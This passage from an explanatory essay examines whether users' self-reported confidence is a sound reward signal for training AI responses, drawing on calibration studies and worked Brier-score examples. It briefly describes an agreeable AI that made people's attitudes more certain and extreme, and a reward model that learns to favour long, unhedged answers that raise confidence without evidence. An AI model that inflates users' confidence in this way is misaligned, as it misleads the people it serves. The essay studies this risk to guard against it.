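The evidence that unpaid self-reports match paid ones suggests that people can describe how sure they feel. Their reports also help predict whether their answers are right. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, measured the chance that someone was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The chance was 0.75 for people without AI and 0.70 for people with ordinary AI help, and the conditions did not differ significantly.

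A change in reported confidence is harder to interpret than a single report. Someone who starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, so a developer who ranks responses by points gained will favour responses given to people who started out unsure. People may also remember their first answer and stay close to it to be consistent. The developer can manage these problems by comparing people who started at similar levels.

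### Whether the response caused the change

Tom might become more confident because he wrote his problem down, thought about it for ten minutes or remembered what a friend had told him. The developer also can't test two responses on him, because reading the first changes his state of mind.

The solution is to randomly assign people to different responses to the same message and compare each group's average change in confidence. In Batista and Griffiths' group without special instructions, individual changes in confidence had a standard deviation of about 23 points. At that level of variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two responses would require about 80 people per response. That is about 160 people for one preference pair, which a single person could provide by comparing the two responses directly.

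Even a randomised test doesn't show which part of the response mattered. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of AI explanations and how sure the AI sounded, then asked people how likely the AI's answer was to be right. These ratings measure trust in the AI's answer, but they are probably close to people's confidence in their own answers, because people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time in the multiple-choice experiments.

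People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they gave a right answer a higher probability of being correct than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could easily be chance. People also trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and "I am not sure" least. A reward model trained on people's reported confidence could therefore learn to favour longer answers without hedges.

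Removing expressions of confidence would discard useful information. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people became better at recognising which answers were right. The models in these experiments are old, but people may react similarly to length and tone in newer systems.

Fluency may have a similar effect. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which instant, fluent answers removed the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their own thinking.

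### Whether being surer is good in itself

Suppose two people each start 50% sure of an answer. Dialogue A leaves one of them 90% sure of a wrong answer, and dialogue B leaves the other 60% sure of a right one. The *Brier score* measures how far a probability is from the truth:

Brier score = (confidence − truth)²,

where truth is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

| | Dialogue A | Dialogue B |
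|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wrong | Right |
| Confidence before and after | 50%, 90% | 50%, 60% |
| Rise in confidence | 40 points | 10 points |
| Brier score before | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| Brier score after | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |

Response A ranks higher by raw confidence, but B has the better Brier score. To build a preference pair from Brier scores, the developer would still need the same context for both responses and enough people to average the scores over.

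The Brier score also penalizes empty reassurance. If someone's evidence makes an answer 60% likely to be right, reporting 60% confidence gives an average score of 0.24. A response that raises their confidence to 90% without adding evidence worsens the average to 0.33, even though the answer is probably right.

People who use AI are often overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with help averaged over 60% confidence even in their wrong judgements, while people without help had low confidence throughout. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with an agreeable AI made people's attitudes more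 certain and more extreme.

People can also be underconfident, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people underestimated their test scores on average, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI help, and the conditions did not differ significantly. A little more confidence would have made their estimates more accurate. Confidence can also help when there is no right answer, as when someone can't choose between two equally good holidays. But a reward model that learns to favor raising confidence could also favor it when people are already overconfident or when a choice could do harm.

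### Without an answer key

Calculating a Brier score requires knowing which answer is right. A developer who knows that can check the response directly, so the user's score adds only information about whether the user understood and believed it. Developers are most tempted to use self-reported confidence when they can't check the response, but in those cases nobody can tell whether a rise in confidence is justified.

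Some answers become known later. Once Tom reports whether his appeal succeeded, the developer can score the probability he gave beforehand. For other questions, the developer can mix in similar ones with known answers and check whether users are right more often when their confidence rises. Unless they are, there is no reason to trust rising confidence on the remaining questions. Even then, the result is encouraging but not proof, because those questions may be harder or more personal.

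When no fact can settle the question, as with many decisions about work or relationships, the developer can ask the person to rate their confidence again after a few days or after showing them a good argument for the other side. This tests whether the confidence is stable, though a stable belief may still be mistaken. If none of these checks is possible, it is safer not to use confidence to label responses as chosen or rejected.

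User confidence can still be a secondary measure. When two responses have both passed an accuracy check, the one that leaves people more confident in the right answer may be the clearer explanation. Raising someone's confidence in the right answer from 60% to 80% improves their Brier score from 0.16 to 0.04. The increase should not exceed what the evidence supports. A large average increase on a contested question is a reason to read those dialogues, because the model may be omitting opposing arguments.

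Label confidence is easier to use, because a wrong report affects only one pair and other raters can check it. If a rater is unsure about a pair, a developer can send it to more people instead of dropping it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Some of the pairs that raters are sure about should also go to extra raters, preferably experts, because most people are confidently wrong about some of them.
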